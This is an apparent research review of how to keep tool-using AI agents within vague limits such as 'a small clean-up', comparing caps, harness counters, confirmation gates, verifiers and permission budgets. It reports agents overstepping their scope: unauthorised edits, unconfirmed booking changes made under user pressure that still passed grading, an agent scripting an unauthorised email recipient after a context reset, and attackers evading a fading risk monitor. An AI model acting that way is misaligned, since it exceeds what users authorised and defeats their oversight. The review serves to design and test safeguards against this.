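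Other recent work on tool-using agents focuses on whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but sorts tool calls into reversibility classes instead of penalising them. *POLAR* (2026) gives each call a score from 0 to 1. A call that a second action can compensate for at a 10% loss scores at most 0.9, and a call with an external side effect scores 0. The system can block calls through a gate and also reports a cumulative loss for the whole sequence.

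*CASEL* (2026) comes closer to limiting a total. It estimates the risk of each tool call and doesn't run a call directly if that risk exceeds a threshold. An optional ledger adds up the estimated risk of the calls already run and compares the sum with a budget. If the threshold is 1 and twelve calls each have an estimated risk of 0.5, all twelve run when the ledger is off. With the ledger on and a budget of 3, the seventh would not run directly. Because the ledger only counts estimated risk, harmless but unwanted edits might add little to the total.

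*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without penalising them. Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs included an unauthorised action, such as writing to the wrong object. The rate was 38.8% in tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% in the others. The benchmark does not test vague amounts such as "small", or whether steps that are each acceptable add up to an unacceptable change.

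### Where the vagueness goes

Naiff and Goel (2023), reviewing this research in *Low-impact agency*, still call the formalisation of low impact "elusive". The formulas are precise, but for each one someone must choose what to measure, how much each part counts and how to weigh impact against the task. A user who writes "small" leaves the same choices open.

Choosing what to measure already means judging which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may release a little toxic waste rather than a larger amount of harmless oxygen, and no value of $\lambda$ corrects this. In the clean-up, counting changed lines instead of files would make a long test look worse than a short but dangerous change to a settings file.

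The best evidence against this objection is that Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and their agents still avoided side effects that nobody had described to them. As few as five random goals were enough. In a gridworld, a designer can therefore leave most of the choice of features to chance. It is much less clear what a random goal would be for an agent that edits software, or whether such goals would account for a reviewer's time.

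Choosing the weight $\lambda$ is harder to avoid. In these gridworlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reaches its goal, and one with a very small $\lambda$ causes side effects again. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the useful range may be tiny, so that a million reductions could change nothing and the next could lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Anyone who tunes the weight by watching the agent also still has to judge when its impact is too large, and the formula was meant to replace that judgement.

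So these definitions only move the vagueness into the choice of features, weights and thresholds. That can still help with incremental drift, because somebody makes that choice once, before the work starts. A user who allows the thermostat to move two degrees from 20°C may have picked the wrong limit, but the limit is still the same at the twelfth move.

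## What keeps the total within the limit?

Four things can limit an agent's work: the wording of the request, a count kept by the harness, a check on each step, and a new decision by the user partway through. These methods limit different things, and several of them don't cap the total. The experiments on them use exact limits on money, permissions or numbers of actions, so they show how well a method holds a total but not how well it works when the limit is a vague word.

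### Replacing the word

The easiest method is to replace "small" with a specific limit before the agent starts. The user can give a number ("change at most ten files"), a list ("change only these ten files") or a stopping condition ("remove the unused functions in the billing folder, then stop").

A numerical cap limits only what it counts. An agent that has reached a cap of ten files can keep tidying inside those ten. If it rewrites 400 lines in each, it changes 4,000 lines and stays within the cap, while changing 20 lines in each of 60 files would exceed the cap but change only 1,200 lines. A second cap, on lines, would prevent the larger rewrite but still allow a one-line change to a settings file that locks every customer out. An agent can do any of this without bad intent, because it is following the user's instructions as written.

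The same thing happens with money. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran agents that kept retrying a failed task under a budget of \$0.0054. Three popular agent frameworks let developers cap turns or iterations, and developers sometimes use those caps to control spending. In Khan's tests, the caps limited the number of calls but not the cost, because some models write much longer answers than others. The worst overshoot was 1,395% of the budget. The limits were exact and the steps accumulated, so the failure came from counting calls instead of spending.

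A list of permitted files is easier to enforce, since the harness can make every other file read-only. The list limits which files the agent changes, but not how much it changes in each one. The user also has to know which files to list, and in a clean-up, finding the untidy files is part of the job. To get around this, the agent can propose a list before it edits anything. The user then sees the whole list at once and, if it has 60 files, can strike out 50.

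A stopping condition gives the work an end, as passing tests do for a bug fix, but it has to suit the task. "Stop when the tests pass" would end the clean-up after the first round, because the tests already pass. "Remove the unused functions, then stop" works better, but the total depends on how many unused functions there are. If 45 files contain unused functions, an agent that follows the instruction exactly will change at least 45 files.

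### Rules that developers write for their models

AI companies also write general rules for how their models should treat limits. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a highly autonomous agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers which side effects are acceptable, such as how much the agent may spend, and when the agent must pause for approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should stay within the scope of its task and permissions. It adds that pausing for confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

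Rules like these help most with a single risky action, such as deleting a database. The clean-up involves no such action. Round fourteen is no more destructive than round two, so a model could fully follow the advice on destructive actions and never find a reason to pause.

An agent can also break an exact written rule when users pressure it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this with simulated airline customers. The airline's policy required the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks when customers cooperated. When customers pushed back the first time the agent asked, with lines such as "just do it and stop asking", Haiku made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and the older model gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

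Concordat is a program that enforces such a rule from outside the model. It hides the tools that change bookings until the customer's latest message contains a "yes". With it, neither model made an unconfirmed change. The design guaranteed this result, because the experiment used the same test for "yes" to open the tools and to count violations. The test is also crude, because "yes, but not that one" would pass it. The stronger evidence is how often the agents broke the rule without Concordat, and how hard the violations were to see afterwards. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks, because the booking ended up as the benchmark expected.

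This experiment suggests that a rule about asking first needs something outside the model to enforce it, and a numerical limit probably does too. But each violation was a single action that broke an exact rule, so the experiment doesn't test vague limits or small actions that add up.

### A count that never resets

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run in loops, finding new work, doing it and starting again without supervision. Most safeguards reset with each new trajectory. The paper introduces LoopHarness, a system that sits around the agent and keeps a count across iterations.

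Their argument for why this bounds the total needs only arithmetic. Let $B$ be the count at which the harness stops the run, and let $m$ be the largest number of counted actions that can take place between two looks at the count. At the last look before the stop, the count was at most $B - 1$, or the run would have ended there. At most $m$ further actions can follow before the next look. The total is therefore at most

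$$B + m - 1.$$

Suppose the harness is set to stop the clean-up at ten files and checks the count after every round of three. The run continues after the third round because the count is only nine. The fourth round brings it to 12 and the harness stops the run, which matches the formula, $10 + 3 - 1 = 12$. If the harness checks after every file, $m$ is 1 and the total is at most ten. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that could run for a thousand rounds of three would still stop at 12 files.

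The argument depends on three conditions. Every action of the relevant kind must go through the counter, the number of actions between checks must have a maximum, and nothing may lower the count. The third condition is the easiest to break by accident. If the clean-up runs as five sessions of four rounds and the count restarts with each session, the agent changes 12 files per session and 60 in total.

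Reducing the count over time works little better than restarting it. Suppose the harness cuts the count by 30% before each round, on the theory that old changes matter less, and then adds the three new files. The count goes 3, 5.1, 6.6, 7.6 and so on, approaching ten but never reaching it, so the harness never stops the run.

Wu and colleagues tested fading on another part of LoopHarness, a risk score that blocks sensitive actions while it is at 0.5 or above. After an attack raised the score to 0.8, it fell by 30% per iteration, to 0.56 and then 0.39. Attackers who waited one iteration were always blocked, but those who waited two succeeded in 97% of episodes. When the score did not fade, waiting never helped. However, in episodes where an attacker's only aim was to raise a score that never faded, the agent never finished all its legitimate work. A count therefore needs some way for an authorised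 person to clear it, which is better than letting it fade over time.

### What to count

LoopHarness as built would not stop the clean-up. It counts an action against the budget only if the action is irreversible and either breaks a rule about authorisation or comes with evidence of an attack. Wu and colleagues chose this so that a long series of approved actions would not look like a runaway agent. The clean-up is such a series. The agent is allowed to edit these files, each edit is reversible, and nobody is attacking, so the count would stay at zero while the agent changed all 60 files.

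LoopHarness relies on a second model to detect unwanted actions that break no rule. If that model detects each bad iteration with a probability of at least $\delta$, the average number of unwanted actions is at most $m/\delta$, where $m$ is the number of actions per iteration. With three actions per iteration and a one-in-two chance of detection, the limit is six. Wu and colleagues describe these actions as the gap between the scope the operator declared and the scope the operator intended. When the declared scope is a word like "small", nearly all the drift falls in that gap, and the bound depends on how well the second model interprets the word. To get the firm bound of 12, the harness would have to count every changed file, including those that look harmless.

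The experiments support using the count for exact limits. Among other things, LoopHarness limits how many times the agent may complete a given task. Attacks on that limit succeeded in 97% of episodes without the system's budget enforcement and in 0.5% with it. Each type of attack targeted a particular part of LoopHarness, so these figures show that the parts work as intended, not how well the system would do in ordinary use. None of the attacks involved a vague limit.

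### What the budget overruns had in common

Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026, drawn from public bug reports on 21 open-source projects. One user of Claude Code lost \$235 in four days when the program got stuck repeatedly compacting its context. The largest reported loss, to a single user of another tool, was about \$2,150. Khan looked for projects where people had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

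The problem in these cases is accumulation rather than vague wording. Khan sorted a wider set of 110 reports, including requests for missing features, by what went wrong. The largest group, with 27 reports, involved agents repeatedly retrying something that had failed. Each retry was small and made sense on its own. In another 12 reports, the software's overall budget was missing or didn't work. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with Khan's categories.

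Many tools add up the cost only after each call returns, which is too late to stop the call that breaks the budget. With \$9 of \$10 spent, a call that costs \$3 takes the total to \$12 before the tool counts it. Khan's program sets aside the most the next call could cost and refuses the call if that much isn't left. It never exceeded its budget in 160 runs with varied model settings. However, its default estimate sets aside roughly four to six times what a call really costs, which ties up money the agent won't need. A four-line counter using the same estimate did equally well when only one agent was spending.

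File edits are easier to control than spending because the harness doesn't have to estimate their size. It has the whole edit before it saves anything, so it can calculate the new total and refuse the edit if that total is over the limit.

### Several agents and one allowance

Agents can overspend a shared balance if they all read it before any of them spends. Khan reproduced this problem with a simple program, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. When the program locked the balance so that only one agent at a time could read and change it, they did not overspend in any run.

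Concordat avoids a shared balance by taking each new agent's allowance out of that of the agent handing it work. If the allowance is counted in files, an agent with ten that gives four to a helper has six left. If the helper passes two of its four to a third agent, it keeps two. However long the chain gets, the allowances still add up to ten, and no agent needs to know what the others are doing.

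The total stays within the limit only if the arithmetic is right. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 10 could hand over −5 and end up with 15. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Concordat also forbids a helper from having an unlimited allowance of anything that is limited for its parent. It currently covers tokens, tool calls and dollars, and would need a new unit to cover changed files.

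Splitting the allowance can waste part of it. If the helper needs only one of its four files, the other three go unused even when the first agent runs out. If two agents edit the same file, that file counts twice against the allowance. In both cases the agents change fewer files than the limit allows, which is safer than changing too many when the user asked for something small.

### Can the agent manage the budget itself?

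An agent that can see its running total may still go over the limit. Heng's teams exceeded a visible allowance in four out of five trials. Even when the harness enforces the limit, the agent has to decide how to use its budget. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this by giving each one six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model had used without a limit. In half of the tests, the model worked as an agent, could see how many actions it had left, and could take no more once they ran out.

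The researchers also ran each problem separately with budgets of different sizes, then used the results to calculate the best way for each model to divide its budget among the six problems. This ideal division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent on programming problems with the smaller budget, solved an average of 2.24 of the six, compared with 3.56 for the ideal division. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ideal division relies on knowing in advance how hard each problem will be. But giving every problem an equal share also beat at least three of the six models when they had no tools and the larger budget.

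When the models had no tools and the smaller budget, they used between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, although the problems were in random order. In the clean-up, an agent with a cap of ten files might likewise use it up on the first ten untidy files it opens and leave the worst one alone, so the user would get a poor clean-up even though the agent stayed within the cap.

Requiring the agent to look at all six programming problems before using more of its budget on any of them raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 problems solved to 4.10, and the two other models tested also improved. Results for mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed, but the programming result is still a reason to have an agent survey the project before it starts editing under a cap. The study used exact budgets, however, so it doesn't show how models interpret vague ones.

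### Caps on each round

A cap on each step is easier to build than a running count because it needs no memory of earlier steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the instructions of contract-review software to improve them. In each iteration, the system may normally edit at most two instructions and add one example. A simple program enforces these limits, and no model can override it.

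As Wahi says, the cap bounds "the rate of accumulation". The system can make at most ten edits in five iterations, about the length of Wahi's runs, but it could make a hundred in fifty without any iteration exceeding the cap. The cap bounds the total only if something else limits the number of iterations.

Setting a limit in two places can also cause problems if the numbers differ, as they did in Wahi's system. The written rules for the model that proposed the edits allowed four edits and three examples per turn, but the enforcing program allowed only two edits and one example. A model that followed its instructions exactly could have its work rejected, and this happened twice. Similarly, if a user writes "at most ten files" in the request but sets the harness to eight, the harness would still prevent an excessive clean-up, but it could reject a nine-file change that follows the request.

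A check on each step does limit the total if it allows no loss at all. Wahi's system keeps a new version only if it passes at least as many training cases as the version before, so even fifty steps can't lower the score. A similar check on the size of a clean-up would have to allow no changes, because "a few more files" at each step can add up to 60.

### Checking each action against the original request

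A smarter check might compare every action with the user's original request. The blog post *Keeping coding agents aligned with the original task* proposes this under the name RefineAct. Its author was moving software to a new server and kept giving coding agents narrow jobs, such as adjusting one setting. The agents created files nobody had asked for and altered the database instead of fixing the configuration. "In isolation, each action looked defensible", the author writes, but the sequence was wrong.

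RefineAct puts a verifier between the agent and the system. The agent proposes an action, the verifier compares it with the original task and its constraints, and the agent must revise any action that fails. The author found that an early prototype often did better than an agent on its own, but the post gives no measurements.

This would catch many of the failures that resemble incremental drift. If the user asks the agent to inspect a setting and the agent tries to edit the database, the action conflicts with the request regardless of what came before. It would also help with an agent that had switched to adding features. But in round fifteen of the clean-up, the verifier would receive a request for "a small clean-up" and a proposal to tidy three files. The proposal would match the request as well as it did in round one, because the verifier's input doesn't include the 42 files the agent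 has already changed.

With that fact added, the verifier could judge whether 45 files out of 200 is a small clean-up, and even a model that interprets "small" generously might reject it. The limit would still be vague, so the verifier might approve 15 files on one occasion and refuse 12 on another. Either decision would be defensible and much better than allowing 60.

### When has one task become another?

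The remaining approach is to ask the user for a new decision. In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) proposes that the system around the agent require new authorisation whenever the task changes materially. An agent with a legitimate goal can still find workarounds that exceed its authority, and Soto argues that its drive to finish shouldn't determine whether they are allowed.

This works when an agent assigned to fix a program tries to change someone's permissions. In the clean-up, though, the task never changes, so a system that asks only about new kinds of work would not ask. For the proposal to work against incremental drift, a large enough total has to count as a material change, and somebody has to decide how large that is.

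The harness can always detect a context reset. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) recommends treating the turn after a reset like a new session and reloading the task and its scope before the agent uses any tools. It cites an OpenAI report in which an agent, after such a reset, began an unrelated and malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. For a vague limit, the harness should also reload the list of changed files, since the words "a small clean-up" are not enough by themselves.

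### Budgets that send the decision to the owner

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a budget for an agent's permissions. The agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Each permission uses a certain amount of the budget per minute, and writing uses more than reading. If the agent asks for something that its owner allows in principle but the remaining budget can't cover, the request goes to the owner.

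A check on the total can apply to permissions instead of edits if the price of a permission depends on everything the agent already holds. Suppose the owner forbids any agent to combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. An agent with one of these pays 1.5 times the basic price for its permissions, an agent with two pays three times, and no agent can buy all three. Collecting permissions one at a time is therefore no cheaper than asking for them together. An agent that has read private data also can't escape the rule by giving up its access, because the system keeps the data on record until the session ends.

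However, the budget refills. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, it holds 600 units and regains 5 per minute, so an agent could spend the initial 600 and another 7,200 over a day. Such a budget limits how fast the agent can use its authority, but the total keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

It also measures access rather than change. In the same example, permission to read and write one project uses 12 units per minute, or 240 for twenty minutes. The total is the same whether the agent changes three files or 60. The owner would have to deduct units for edits and turn off the refill to limit a clean-up. The proposal is untested, and its figures come from a simulation meant to show how the parts fit together.

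### The cost of asking

Every approval request interrupts someone, and people who receive many may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if a user has a 93% chance of approving each round of the clean-up, whatever it contains, and a refusal ends the run, the agent would get past ten files in about 75% of runs and reach all 60 in about 23%.

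Asking the owner less often makes each question more useful. In one simulated example, an agent manipulated by a malicious message tries to access one private project after another. The budget covers the first eight. The system then combines the next 22 requests into one, so the owner sees that an agent meant to summarise bug reports is asking for 22 private projects. That is much harder to approve by habit than 22 separate requests.

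Requiring an agent to get approval before acting can also make it fail tasks. In Sikaroudi's tests with Haiku under pressure, the agent that had to wait for a "yes" completed 105 of 128 runs, compared with 112 for the ordinary agent. The difference could be chance, but in 11 of the 13 runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the restricted agent had given up on an impatient customer and transferred them to a human. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to explain the rule and ask again. In the later runs with gpt-4.1, the restricted agent passed slightly more tasks than the ordinary one, though the change of model makes it hard to tell whether the instructions helped.

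The total can also drift through repeated approvals. Suppose the harness stops the clean-up at ten files and asks, "May the agent change ten more?" That request seems just as modest at 20, 30, 40 and 50 files, so a user who says yes five times has approved 60 files without ever wanting that many. Parkinson and colleagues warn of the same effect when owners make temporary permissions permanent, since additions that are reasonable one by one can leave an agent with far too much access. The question should therefore include the total since the start: "The agent has changed 50 of your 200 files. You asked for a small clean-up. May it change ten more?"

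### The 200-file clean-up under each method

In the table, the agent tries to tidy three new files in each of twenty rounds, as in the original example. The user would have been happy with about ten.

| Method | Files changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A small clean-up" and nothing else | 60 | The whole amount |
| "At most ten files", in the request only | 9 or 10 if the agent keeps count, up to 60 if it doesn't | Whether the agent complies, and how much it changes in each file |
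| A list of ten files, with the rest read-only | At most 10 | How much it changes in each file |
| "Remove unused functions, then stop" | As many as contain one | The number, which the user may not know |
| The harness counts files and stops the run after the round that reaches ten | 12 | How much changes in each file |
| The harness refuses any edit that would bring the total above ten | At most 10 | How much changes in each file |
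| The harness stops the run at ten but restarts the count in each of five sessions | 60 | The number of sessions |
| LoopHarness's own rule for what to count | 60 | Every edit that breaks no rule |
| A cap of two files per round | 40 | The number of rounds |
| A verifier compares each edit with the request | Probably 60 | The total, unless the verifier receives it |
| The user approves each round | Anything up to 60 | Whether the user adds up the rounds |
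| The harness asks the user when the total reaches ten | 12, then whatever the user allows | Whether later questions state the total |

The methods that stop near ten all compare the work with a fixed limit, most of them by keeping a running total. The exception is the list of files, which needs no total because the user has decided in advance everything the agent may touch.

A weakness of most of the successful methods is that they count only files. The harness could also count changed lines and stop at whichever limit it reaches first, for example ten files or 300 lines. It could ask before any change to the settings file.

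That doesn't settle whether ten is the right number. If the user hasn't given a number, the harness can use one to decide when to ask the user about continuing, rather than when to stop. The acceptable limits for this clean-up range from eight to fifteen files. If the harness asks before the agent goes past eight, a user who had fifteen in mind has to answer one unnecessary question, but if it waits until fifteen, a user who had eight in mind has seven extra files to review or undo. Answering the question is usually less work, so the harness should ask at the low end of the range, and even earlier when the agent is sending emails or spending money.
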